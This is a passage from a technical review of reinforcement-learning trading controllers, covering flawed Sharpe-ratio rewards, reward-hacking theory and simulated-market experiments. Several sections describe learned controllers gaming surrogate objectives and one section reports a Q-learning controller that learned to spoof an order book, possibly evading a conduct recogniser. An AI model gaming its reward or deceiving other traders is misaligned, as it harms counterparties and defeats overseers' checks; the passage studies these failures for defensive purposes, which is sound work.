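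In the paper's example, positions and returns are about 0.01, so the mean profit is about 10⁻⁴ and the variance about 10⁻⁸. The paper gives the ratio of mean to variance as roughly 1, but it is about 10,000. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation would give roughly 1.

How much this affects the paper's backtests depends on a later step. The program shifts the network's scores so that they sum to zero, then scales them to satisfy the leverage constraint described in section 3. If it always scales portfolios to the full limit, the size of the network's output has no effect on the trades, and neither does the position size that e favours. If it only shrinks portfolios that exceed the limit, portfolios below it keep their size. The paper's description fits both readings. Its convergence proof applies the objective to the raw output, so the effect of e remains there.

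Even when the portfolio's size is fixed, dividing the mean return by the variance can rank portfolios differently from the Sharpe ratio. A portfolio with a mean return of 0.10% and a standard deviation of 1% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.100, and another with a mean of 0.06% and a standard deviation of 0.7% has a ratio of 0.086. Dividing by the variance instead gives 10.0 and 12.2, which ranks the second portfolio higher.

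The printed formula also takes the mean and variance across coins on one day, not across days. If each of the 61 coins adds 0.05% to the account one day and subtracts 0.05% the next, the account gains and then loses about 3%, but the variance is zero on both days. The denominator therefore measures how unevenly the coins contributed on a given day, whereas the account's Sharpe ratio uses how much its return varies from day to day.

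Khubiyev and colleagues try to make the objective sensitive to position size by multiplying the ratio by the average gap between the chosen weight and the asset's actual return. They intend this factor as a penalty, but if training maximises the product, a wider gap raises the score whenever the ratio is positive. In the version with squared gaps, the score of a large portfolio grows in proportion to position size, so without rescaling, training would push the controller towards ever larger positions. Subtracting the gap, as with an ordinary penalty, would avoid this problem.

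### Selling insurance against rare losses

Even a correctly calculated Sharpe ratio can rise without skill. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2007) shows that investors can game many popular performance measures, and that the effect can be substantial even when trading costs are high. A turnover penalty is therefore unlikely to prevent such gaming.

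One way to raise a risk-adjusted ratio without skill is to sell insurance against rare losses. For the three-outcome market in section 4, the table compares the portfolio that maximises expected logarithmic wealth with the one that has the highest possible Sharpe ratio at the same prices. Both have an expected return of 12.4%.

| Portfolio | Good market (80%) | Poor market (15%) | Worst market (5%) | Sharpe ratio | Ratio in a record without the worst market |
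|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic investor | +25.0% | −28.6% | −66.7% | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | +22.1% | −7.0% | −84.3% | 0.51 | 1.65 |

For each $100 in the second portfolio, the investor in effect sells $17.70 of insurance against the worst market for $2.65. The investor also gives up $2.95 in the good market, which is worth $1.89 today, and uses the proceeds of both trades to buy $21.60 of extra wealth in the poor market. These trades are made at market prices and need no forecast. The ratio rises because two of the three outcomes are now similar and the third is disastrous, whereas all three differed moderately before.

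The measured improvement can be large even though the true improvement is small. A record of five independent periods has a 77% chance of not including the worst market. In a typical record without that market, the second portfolio's ratio is almost twice the first's.

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann et al., 2002) derives the general conditions for the highest expected Sharpe ratio and gives fixed rules for reaching it with two or more options. A controller that can't trade options can still imitate selling them by buying as the price falls and selling as it rises. This makes its position largest just before a fall becomes a crash. The cushion rule in section 2 does the opposite and reduces the position as the price falls.

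### Changing the risk after good or bad luck

A controller can also raise the ratio by adjusting how much risk it takes based on its past returns. Suppose an asset's monthly returns have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 4%. The controller holds 100% of the account in the asset for one year, and the institution will calculate the Sharpe ratio after two years. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 4% in the first year, returns in line with expectations in the second, and a leverage limit of 300%.

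| Average monthly return in year one | Best position in year two | Two-year monthly ratio if the position stays at 100% | Ratio with the best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0% | 49% | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| +0.5% | 191% | 0.187 | 0.196 |
| −1.0% | 300% | 0.000 | 0.109 |

After a lucky year, the controller halves its position because ordinary returns would dilute the good record. After a losing year, it takes as much risk as it can because the second year must outweigh the first. The asset is equally attractive in all three cases. After the losing year, the account is down about 12%, and a risk manager would want a smaller position, not one three times as large.

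The differential Sharpe ratio rewards this switch directly. Its term in R² lowers the reward for volatile returns when the running mean A is positive and raises it when A is negative. With a standard deviation of 1% and a running mean of −0.1%, an even bet on gaining or losing 5% has an average reward of 1.30, compared with 0.05 for holding cash. With a running mean of +0.1%, the rewards are −1.30 for the bet and −0.05 for cash. The downside version has the same flaw, since a negative A turns its penalty on large losses into a bonus.

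A controller can learn to switch only if it can vary its position size and observes A and B, or enough of its past returns to reconstruct them. Moody and Saffell's controller can only be neutral, or long or short by a fixed amount, so it can't triple its position after a bad year. Giving a controller continuous positions and its own running averages makes the reward easier to learn, but also easier to game.

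### A measure that resists manipulation

Goetzmann and colleagues characterise a manipulation-proof performance measure, which resembles an average of a power utility function over the return history:

Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ average of [(1 + r) / (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ) }.

Here r is the portfolio's return in one period, f is the risk-free return, Δt is the length of the period in years, and ρ is a positive number that measures risk aversion. If ρ is 1, the formula becomes the average logarithmic return per year above the risk-free rate. Θ is the steady yearly return above the risk-free rate that would give the same score as the actual record.

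In the three-outcome market, with a period of one year and ρ at 1, the logarithmic investor scores 7.3% and the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio scores 5.6%. With ρ at 2, their scores fall to 0% and −12.8%. Selling insurance lowers the score at this higher ρ because the loss of 84.3% is given so much weight.

Three properties of the formula block the methods described above. Every extra gain raises Θ, so a large gain never counts against the controller. Losses lower Θ at an increasing rate as they grow. Each period's term depends only on that period's return, so a lucky or unlucky year doesn't change how much risk is best in the next one.

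The last property also solves the problem of daily rewards. For a fixed number of periods, maximising Θ on a record is the same as maximising the sum of

[(1 + r) / (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

which a program can pay out one step at a time, without running averages. With ρ at 1, apart from the risk-free rate, this is the logarithmic reward from section 1. When training maximises the expected sum over many random episodes, the term for each return still doesn't depend on the others.

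Like the other formulas in section 1, Θ does not account for crashes missing from the record. As a result, when the record omits the worst market and ρ is 2, the insurance seller again scores higher than the logarithmic investor, at 15.1% against 11.1%.

Θ also ignores the order of returns. Ten monthly losses of 2% have the same effect on the score whether they are spread over ten years or consecutive, but consecutive losses cause a drawdown of 18.3%. An institution with a drawdown limit therefore has to add that limit separately.

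Stale prices can also raise the score. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves the account down 1%. If the quoted price lags, the recorded returns may be 0% and −1%, which leave the account at the same final value. With ρ at 2, the score per period rises from −1.0% to −0.5%. A controller trained on such prices could learn to prefer assets that rarely trade.

The institution also has to choose ρ, and a higher value can reverse the ranking of two honest strategies. The measure does not show whether the trading was lawful, or how much capital the strategy could handle, except as reflected in the recorded trading costs.

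Although Θ resists manipulation, pay based on it can still be gamed. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no predictive ability can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even if it postpones payments, claws back bonuses or imposes penalties. A controller's developers, if paid according to Θ, may have a reason to choose strategies with hidden crash risk.

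### When a surrogate is safe to maximise

The Sharpe ratio is a surrogate that can rise while performance on the true goal gets worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a surrogate cannot fail in this way. They call a surrogate hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise its expected total while lowering that of the true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

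Three trading policies illustrate their main result:

| Policy | Surrogate score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 0 | 0 |
| Trade moderately | 5 | 5 |
| Trade aggressively | 8 | 6 |

The surrogate overstates the value of aggressive trading, but it ranks the three policies correctly. A fourth policy could trade aggressively in 70% of episodes and hold cash in the rest. Its surrogate score is 5.6 and its true score is 4.2, so the surrogate ranks it above moderate trading even though its true score is lower.

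Skalse and colleagues prove that when the controller can choose from all randomised policies, it can almost always raise the surrogate while lowering the true objective. The only exceptions are pairs of reward functions that rank every policy identically and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same score. This is because expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the controller is limited to policies that score close to the best on the surrogate, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

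For any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable surrogate that doesn't rank the list exactly as the true reward does. A desk that uses a score to choose among five finished strategies is therefore safer than one that lets training search all policies. But this result doesn't show that the desk's own score is unhackable. To check that, someone has to judge the five strategies by the true goal.

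The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A Sharpe ratio over a whole episode doesn't fit this form. The definition is also strict, because a single pair of wrongly ranked policies makes a surrogate hackable, even if training would never find them. Hackability therefore means that a bad outcome is possible, but not necessarily likely. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the set of policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or stop relying on reward maximisation. The exposure caps in section 3 limit the set of policies.

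### Staying near a trusted strategy

Institutions often have a strategy they already trust, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a strategy, called the base policy, to define reward hacking. A surrogate is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a surrogate earns less true reward than the base policy.

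The traffic example uses a simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good surrogate for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize it learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The correlation no longer holds because normal drivers hardly ever block on-ramps.

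Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain / σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [surrogate gain / σ(surrogate) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are differences in average reward per step between the new policy and the base policy. The correlation r and the standard deviations σ come from the states and actions that the base policy visits. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

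If a desk's existing strategy holds concentrated positions on 20% of days and the new controller does so on 40% but is otherwise identical, χ² is 0.25. With a correlation of 0.8 and a surrogate gain of 0.4 standard deviations, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the controller held concentrated positions on 60% of days with the same surrogate gain, χ² would be 1 and the bound would be −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

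Realistic gains in trading are much smaller, because daily profit is mostly noise. Even a gain of 0.05 standard deviations a day would be large, adding about 0.8 to a yearly Sharpe ratio. For a gain of that size, the bound guarantees a true gain only if χ² is below 0.126, even with a correlation of 0.99. Under that limit, the controller in the same example could raise its share of concentrated days from 20% to at most 34%.

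To use the bound in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the surrogate. They train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the divergence. They then lower the reward for behaviour that is rare under the base policy and train with PPO.

A common alternative keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the base policy's in each state. This can fail because small differences add up. A controller that buys just 0.5% of the account more than the old strategy each day holds an extra 50% after 100 days. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the surrogate put too much weight on the cost of insulin, Laidlaw and colleagues measured these true rewards, in thousands:

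| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Surrogate only | −599.0 |
| Surrogate, staying close in actions (chi-squared) | −74.8 |
| Surrogate, staying close in states and actions (chi-squared) | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The figures are medians over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight tried for each method. A trading desk would need to measure the true goal to find that weight. None of the five test environments involved trading.

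A desk could apply the method by asking risk managers to score a sample of the existing strategy's days on everything the institution cares about, and then estimating the correlation between those scores and the surrogate. If the sample contains no crash, as can happen with any record, the correlation may look close to 1 and the suggested penalty close to zero, even though the two rewards would differ sharply in a crash.

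The bound also applies only if the new controller does nothing that the base policy never does. This usefully rules out selling options if the base policy never sold any. But many existing strategies are fixed rules that choose one position in each situation, so any other position breaks the condition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound also holds when only states are compared, if the reward doesn't depend on the action. A desk could use that version by including holdings and trading costs in the state, but the base policy must still have reached each of the new controller's holdings under similar conditions.

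The guarantee is only relative to the old strategy. If that strategy earns its returns by selling crash insurance, a controller that stays close to it will probably do the same.

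## Experiments in simulated markets where the best policy is known

Mathematicians have calculated the best policy for a few simplified markets. An experimenter can train a controller in one of them, measure how far it falls short of that policy, and trace the shortfall to a cause. Nobody can measure the shortfall on real prices, because nobody knows the best policy for them.

### Splitting a shortfall into its causes

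In a solved market, the experimenter can separate the three causes from section 1 (the formula, the training market and the optimiser) by calculating the policies between the best one and the learned one. In the one-period example from section 3, an investor who holds 20% should increase the holding to 40%. Suppose the designer's formula charges for trading twice, the training market has an expected return of 0.054 per unit of weight instead of 0.06, and the trained controller doesn't trade at all.

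| Policy | Final weight | Score on the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true objective | 40% | 1.200% |
| Best for the formula with the double charge | 30% | 1.140% |
| Best for that formula in the training market | 25% | 1.065% |
| Learned controller | 20% | 0.960% |

Of the 0.240-point shortfall, the formula accounts for 0.060 points, the training market for 0.075 and the optimiser for 0.105. Errors can also cancel. If faulty training had left the controller at 35%, it would have scored 1.185%, more than the best policy for its own formula, and a better optimiser would have lowered the score.

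### A broker whose best trading speed is known

In the game that Wong and Campajola use, the broker's payoff is

final cash + final inventory × price − (final inventory)².

The last term is a soft limit on the position left at the end of the day. The best trading speed is a weighted sum of the broker's inventory, the informed trader's inventory, the price impact of past trades, the informed trader's private signal, and the flow of other client orders. The weights change through the day according to known equations.

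Wong and Campajola reward the controller at each of 5,000 steps with the change in this sum, rather than giving it the whole sum at the end. They leave out the part of each change caused by unpredictable price moves. This part averages zero whatever the broker does, so the expected total reward equals the expected payoff up to a fixed constant. PPO is trained and tested in the same simulator, so any shortfall beyond tiny rounding effects comes from the optimiser.

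The experiments train one network that uses only current observations and another with a memory of past ones. The table gives average shortfalls from the reference policy over five random seeds.

| Experiment | Network without memory | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|
| No other client orders, all quantities visible | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| Random client orders, all quantities visible | 7.19 | 39.32 |
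| Random client orders, trader's inventory and signal hidden | 21.81 | 24.24 |

The reference earns only 0.13 with random client orders, so a shortfall of 7.19 means a large loss (the payoff of −7.06 reported in section 1). PPO came close to the best policy in the simplest version, so a basic programming fault is unlikely, but random client orders were enough to make it fail.

### What the diagnostics rule out

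The copying test from section 1 makes it unlikely that the network was too small. After the network without memory learned to copy the reference action, it controlled the broker with a typical error of 2.1 units of trading speed, where the permitted range is −100 to 100. The test left out random client orders, but they add only one term to the weighted sum, so the same network could probably learn the full rule.

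The network with memory copied the reference policy almost as well on states that policy had visited, with an error of 2.6. Once the network controlled the broker, its error rose to at least 11.9, and far higher with some seeds, probably because small mistakes led it into states for which it had seen no examples. A desk that trains a controller to imitate its traders therefore has to test the controller while it trades, not just check that it matches past decisions.

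The critic did well on the usual measure, explaining about 93% of the variation in total future reward. But it ranked nearby actions correctly only 51.7% of the time (section 1), and 49.3% of the time in the 71 cases where one action was clearly better in simulation. The two actions differed by 20 units of speed for one step, which changes the inventory by 0.004. Such a small effect is hard to detect among the much larger differences between good and bad states. Wong and Campajola consider this a plausible cause of the failure, though they did not repair the critic to see whether the payoff recovered.

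They also retrained the network with one change at a time. Removing the price from its inputs made no consistent difference, and neither did removing a small correction for discrete time steps from its reward. Multiplying every reward by 100, as switching from dollars to cents would do, lowered the payoff with all five seeds.

### Extra rewards that keep the ranking of policies

Designers often add rewards so that a controller learns sooner whether it is doing well. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds

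γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1. If the potentials along an episode are 0, −10, −4 and 0, the added rewards are −10, +6 and +4, which sum to zero. The sum is always the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, the sum depends only on the starting state, which the controller doesn't choose. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. Wong and Campajola rely on a proof of this by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999.

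A drawdown penalty generally changes the ranking of policies, because the points it subtracts are never added back, and a policy that avoids the fall loses none. With a potential equal to minus the drawdown, the program would add the points back when the account recovers. That could help a controller learn which trades cause drawdowns, but it can't impose a limit, for the reason given in section 2's discussion of adding back the increase penalty.

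A designer can easily break the cancellation by discounting future rewards at γ = 0.99 a day but leaving γ out of the shaping term. A penalty of about 1% of the drawdown then remains for every day the account spends below its peak, which accidentally changes the best policy.

Wong and Campajola tried the most informative potential possible, the expected future payoff under the best policy. With this potential, the expected reward at each step is a negative constant times the squared distance from the best trading speed, so even a controller that looked only one step ahead would have the right objective. But the average payoff rose by only 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), with improvement in three of five seeds. Shaping also made the reward at each step about 75% more variable. Earlier feedback did not reliably solve the problem, although the interval is too wide to rule out a useful effect.

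### When some of the state is hidden

In the version with hidden information, the broker can't see the informed trader's inventory or signal. It can work out each past order from the change in its own inventory, then calculate the signal behind that order because it knows the rule the informed trader follows. Wong and Campajola built a controller that puts these estimates into the known solution, and it fell short by only 0.0006. The comparison favours this controller, since PPO did not have the game's equations. But the result shows that the broker's history contained enough information to trade well, and that the network with memory failed to use it.

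This strengthens the case in section 2 for giving a controller its account's peak as an input instead of relying on a network's memory.

### Learning a correction to a known policy

PPO did less damage when it started from a good policy. Wong and Campajola froze the policy calculated for an execution cost of 0.0012, changed the actual cost, and trained a network to add a correction, initially zero, to each action.

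| Real execution cost | Recalculated policy | Frozen policy | Frozen policy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.530 | 0.296 | 0.302 |
| 0.0012 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 0.0018 | −0.158 | −0.162 | −0.161 |

At half the original cost, the correction closed 2.22% of the gap, as section 1 reported, and it helped with all five seeds. In the other two cases the change was too small to distinguish from zero. At the original cost, the reference policy earned 0.069 here and 0.13 in the main experiment, which used different test paths. Differences of a few hundredths between the two experiments therefore mean little, but policies within a row can be compared directly because they were tested on the same paths.

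A policy built for twice the real cost loses 0.234, or 44% of the achievable payoff, while one built for two thirds of the real cost loses only 0.004. A turnover penalty equal to the real cost would have much the same effect as doubling that cost, so the double charge described in section 3 would cause a large loss in this game. The optimiser's shortfall of 7.19 was still about 30 times larger than the 0.234 loss.

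### A similar problem that PPO nearly solves

Bergault, Bodor and Guéant (2025), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, trained PPO on a closely related task and came close to the optimum. In this task, a trading desk must accept a random flow of client orders and chooses how fast to offset them in the market. The objective subtracts execution costs and a penalty on squared inventory throughout the day. If costs grow with the square of trading speed, the best speed is proportional to inventory, and the desk should trade faster as the day ends.

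PPO learned nearly this rule. With costs proportional to the amount traded, it also learned not to trade within a range of inventories, like the no-trade region in section 3. Outside that range, it moved the inventory back gradually, whereas the best policy trades to the edge of the range at once. With both kinds of cost, its average reward was within 0.5% of the numerical solution's.

Bergault and his co-authors trained differently from Wong and Campajola in several ways. They divided the day into 100 steps instead of 5,000. They trained first on the last tenth of the day and then moved the starting time earlier, because training on full days from the start could settle on a worse policy. They then used 50 million steps on full days, which is 500,000 simulated days, while Wong and Campajola's four million steps cover only 800. The broker in Bergault's experiment also has to respond to more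 quantities, including another trader's signal. No experiment changes these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made PPO succeed.

The 0.5% figure is also a poor guide to how PPO handles extreme positions. PPO's errors grew at large inventories, which Bergault and colleagues attribute to how rarely such inventories occurred in training. As the controller learned to avoid large inventories, it had even fewer chances to learn how to reduce one. A burst of client orders could still create such a position, and a risk manager would give it far more weight than it has in the average.

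Errors on the side of caution also cost money. A market maker posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and earns the spread between them. In *Signature Methods for Optimal Market Making* (2026), two learned controllers produced patterns similar to a known optimum, but their spreads were wider and more variable, so they traded less. This might look prudent on a risk report, but the objective already penalized risk, so the extra caution was an error.

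### Staying within a limit and still choosing badly

A controller that always obeys a hard limit can still choose the wrong position. Jeon, Huh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pontryagin-Guided Adjoint-to-Control Recovery for Constrained Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, measured this error in a market where the best portfolio without short sales is known. Their network can output only positive weights, so every portfolio obeyed the limit, but the typical error was 9.1 percentage points per asset with 10 assets and 1.1 points with 100. In a separate check with three seeds, most of the improvement came in the first 500 rounds of training, and another 500 added little.

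They then corrected the trained policy. Their program simulates many futures from the current state and estimates the value of extra wealth and how quickly that value falls as wealth grows. With these estimates, choosing the best permitted portfolio becomes a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear limits. Standard software solves it exactly. The error fell to about 0.02 points with 10 assets and 0.03 with 100.

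Most of the original error therefore came from training rather than the limit. The size of the improvement is less informative, because in this simple market most of the estimated values cancel out and the quadratic program is almost the textbook solution. Jeon and colleagues also tested a market with predictable returns, where the known solution no longer applies, so they could show only that the correction solves the problem defined by its own estimates.

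Comparing two training methods in the same market isolates the optimiser's effect more directly. Huh and Koo (2026), in *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier*, consider an investor who knows the probabilities of different average returns but not which one applies. The reference is a constant portfolio with a known formula. They compared PPO with a method that calculates how a small change in each weight would alter final wealth. Both methods used the same simulator and objective, and a similar number of simulated steps. With 100 assets and little uncertainty about average returns, PPO's portfolio was 0.167 from the reference, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The other method's distance was 0.0026, about 65 times smaller.

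A constant portfolio is easy for a network to represent, so Huh and Koo attribute the gap mainly to optimisation. But the better method has to differentiate through the simulator's equations, which it can't do with a real market. If those equations are wrong, the method will still find the best policy for the simulated market more accurately, but that policy may not be best for the real one.

A cap on position size can also make training harder. *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (2020) compared learned traders with known reference strategies under different costs and risk controls, and found the cap the most difficult case. The best strategy under the cap rarely changes its position, so the reward for any one decision varies widely. The most reliable fix was to clip the position and add a soft penalty near the cap, which gave the controller a signal before it reached the limit.

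### A pairs-trading test without a known optimum

*Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning* (Petre-Luca, 2026) shows how much harder diagnosis is when the best policy is unknown. In this bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Petre-Luca trains PPO to trade pairs of related stocks, such as Visa and Mastercard. A pair's spread is the price of one stock minus a multiple of the other's. If the spread tends to return to its average, a trader can profit by selling it when it is unusually high and buying it when it is unusually low.

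Petre-Luca trained two controllers on simulated prices fitted to 2016–2019 and tested them on real prices from 2020 to 2023. The constrained controller can choose only the size and direction of a hedged position, while the free controller chooses each stock's weight separately. Both have a gross exposure limit of 100%, earn 5% a year on unused cash and maximise logarithmic growth. The comparison strategy is a simple rule, not proven optimal, that enters when the spread is two standard deviations from its average and exits near the average or at a stop-loss.

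| Visa and Mastercard, 2020–2023 | Return a year, no costs | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Average gross exposure, no costs | Return a year, 0.1% cost | Sharpe ratio, 0.1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained controller | 7% | 0.32 | 80% | 3% | −0.36 |
| Free controller | 11% | 0.23 | 76% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Simple rule | 8% | 0.65 | 43% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Holding both stocks | 11% | 0.19 | 100% | 11% | 0.19 |

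The constrained controller usually picked the right direction but kept trading when the spread offered little profit. Without costs in its reward, its average daily turnover was 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the rule. Adding costs cut its turnover to 0.09, but its average exposure rose to 83%. The controller still didn't learn to stay out of the market, because a charge for changing positions also discourages closing them.

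Without costs, the free controller earned more mainly by holding both stocks while the market rose. Some of its trades exploited the spread, but its return only matched buying and holding the two stocks. With costs, it kept most of its money in cash and had the best Sharpe ratio on this pair. On McDonald's and Yum! Brands, its Sharpe ratio with costs was 0.19, below the rule's 0.24, and varied by 0.47 between seeds.

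The experiment used only four seeds, and Petre-Luca chose the two pairs for the main comparison partly because their spreads still returned to average in the test period, which a trader could not have known in 2019. For the constrained controller without costs, the text gives Sharpe ratios of 0.22 and 0.11 on the two pairs, but the results table gives 0.32 and −0.15. The rule also earns more interest because it holds more cash. Without interest, the constrained controller would have returned about 6% on Visa and Mastercard and the rule about 5%, though the rule would still have had the higher Sharpe ratio.

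The constrained controller could have stayed in cash and been rewarded for the interest, so neither the position limit nor the reward formula forced it to keep trading. Either PPO failed to learn when to stay out, or the simulated spreads were profitable more often than the real ones. Running the simple rule in the simulator would help distinguish these explanations. If the rule also beat the controller there, PPO must have missed a better policy. If the rule beat the controller only on real prices, the training market would be the more likely cause.

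### What a known answer leaves out

In a simulated market with a known best policy, the true goal is a formula. An experiment can show that a reward reproduces this formula, as Wong and Campajola's experiment does, but it can't show that the formula captures what an institution wants. For example, the scores in the broker game don't depend on whether the trades were lawful or whether the firm could survive a crash that the model doesn't include.

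The limits in these experiments are also simpler than those in most mandates. They include penalties on squared inventory, a ban on short sales and a cap on position size, but none depends on the account's past peak. Hsieh's backward calculation from section 2 could provide a reference policy for a drawdown limit. An experimenter could then train one controller with each drawdown penalty and measure which came closest to the reference policy. This would separate the error caused by the penalty from the error caused by PPO.

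A controller that matches the reference policy has learned the best response only to the simulation's assumed prices, costs and order flows, so a payoff of 0.13 in the broker game does not predict a real broker's profit. In real markets, the probabilities are unknown and change over time. Of the eight stock pairs in Petre-Luca's thesis, only three had spreads that passed a standard statistical test for returning to their average in 2016–2019, and one of those three failed it in 2020–2023.

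When the best policy is known, a training method's failure is more informative than its success. If the method can't find a weighted sum of five numbers even with a correct reward and millions of practice steps, a trading desk should not assume that it has found the best policy on noisy historical prices. If the method succeeds in the simulation, the desk still has to test the formula and the market model.

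## Experiments in simulated markets where the controller affects other traders

Historical prices do not respond to a controller's orders. If a controller places a large order on a live exchange and cancels it a second later, some traders may change their own prices. In a backtest they can't react, so the controller cannot profit from misleading them. Two controllers that run separately on the same price history also can't affect each other, so they can't learn to compete less aggressively. To study manipulation or collusion, an experimenter needs a simulated market in which the controller's orders move prices and other traders respond.

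### A controller that learned to mislead other traders

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone trades against them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a controller would start spoofing when its designer intended only that it make a profit, and how to prevent this.

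Byrd's simulated stock exchange has 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who compare the price with their own estimate of value, and ten fast traders who forecast prices from the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade. The controller learns by Q-learning. It can buy at once, place a waiting order to buy, renew or cancel waiting orders, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward is the profit on each closed position minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It can't sell short or hold more than a fixed number of shares, so its exposure always has a hard limit.

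To build a recogniser, Byrd ran a hand-written spoofing program in the same market and cut every trader's orders into sequences of 20 actions. Of the 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% came from the spoofing program. Byrd then trained a neural network to score each sequence between 0 and 1. It missed one of the about 17,000 spoofing sequences in the test set and raised 36 false alarms.

| Controller | Recogniser score | Mean daily profit | Mean daily result of order-book traders |
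|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learned, can only buy at once, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learned, all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learned, recogniser in the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learned, recogniser in the choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The controller learned to spoof when it had all actions available and no recogniser. Its profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders. The recogniser cut the profit for the largest size (shown in the table) by about two thirds, but also eliminated rare, very large losses. Byrd suspects these losses occurred when other traders accepted the misleading orders.

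### What the recogniser changed, and what it can miss

Byrd's conduct penalty multiplies the profit on a closed position by one minus the recogniser's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.75 counts as $250. The penalty can shrink the reward for spoofing but never make it negative. Using the averages in the table, the unguided controller's $61,764 would count as about $15,400 at the same score, or 38 times the $405 that the restricted controller earned honestly. The score would have to exceed about 0.993 before the restricted controller's reward was larger.

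The second method applies the recogniser when the controller chooses an action. The program adds each possible action to the recent history, scores the result, and multiplies the action's estimated value by one minus that score. This works if the value is positive, but if every action is expected to lose money, it moves a suspicious action's value towards zero and makes the action more attractive. With values of −1 for an honest action and −2 for a suspicious one scored at 0.9, the chance of choosing the suspicious action rises from 27% to 69%. Subtracting a penalty from the value would avoid this problem.

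It is less certain that the guided controllers stopped spoofing. Byrd equates spoofing with a high score from the same recogniser that guided the training. The guided controllers still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much as they did against that rule. Some of the extra profit may be legitimate, since waiting orders are lawful and the honest controllers made little or no use of them. But the losses would also be expected if the controllers had found a form of deception that the recogniser scores low. A second recogniser, kept out of training, would help distinguish these explanations.

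The recogniser probably misses some spoofing. Its examples of spoofing all came from variations of one program, so it may have learned patterns specific to that program. Knowing only whether each action placed or cancelled an order was almost enough to identify the program. The recogniser also processes only 20 actions at a time. Byrd cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by resembling an ordinary market maker. Byrd also acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser detects.

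### When manipulation is the best policy

Byrd's result comes from one algorithm in one simulated market. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas study when manipulation is the best policy in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. Under those conditions, any algorithm good enough to find the best policy will manipulate. García Arenas (2025) develops the model further in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

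The controller is a market maker that trades one unit at a time. It observes its inventory and whether the order book contains more buying interest, more selling interest or a balance. It can place small or large orders, but no action is manipulative by itself. Manipulation appears only when the controller places a large order on one side and then tries to profit from the reaction by trading on the other. The reward at each step is

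change in wealth − α × (inventory)²,

where α measures aversion to inventory. A hard cap also limits the inventory.

Suppose the controller holds q units and wants to sell one. It can sell at once and lose half the bid-ask spread, or place a waiting order that earns half the spread if it is filled, which happens with probability p. Looking one step ahead, the waiting order is better if

α < (1 + p) × spread / [2(1 − p)(2q − 1)].

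The threshold is 0.47 cents with two units, a one-cent spread and p at 0.48. It rises to 0.63 cents if misled traders raise p to 0.58. These probabilities are close to García Arenas's five-second estimates for Apple shares when the order book is balanced and when it is full of buyers, respectively. Manipulation is worth considering because it makes a cheap way of trading more likely to succeed.

The controller also risks having the misleading order filled. At an inventory of two, an unwanted purchase raises the penalty from 4α to 9α. A controller with a high α therefore sells at once, while one with a low α manipulates more often. Narrower spreads reduce the range of α for which manipulation is worthwhile, and at a spread of zero it never is. The hard cap blocks further purchases only when inventory is at the maximum.

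An inventory penalty thus affects conduct as well as risk. If an institution lowers α to earn more from market making, the best policy may change from honest to manipulative, even though the institution has changed nothing that explicitly concerns conduct.

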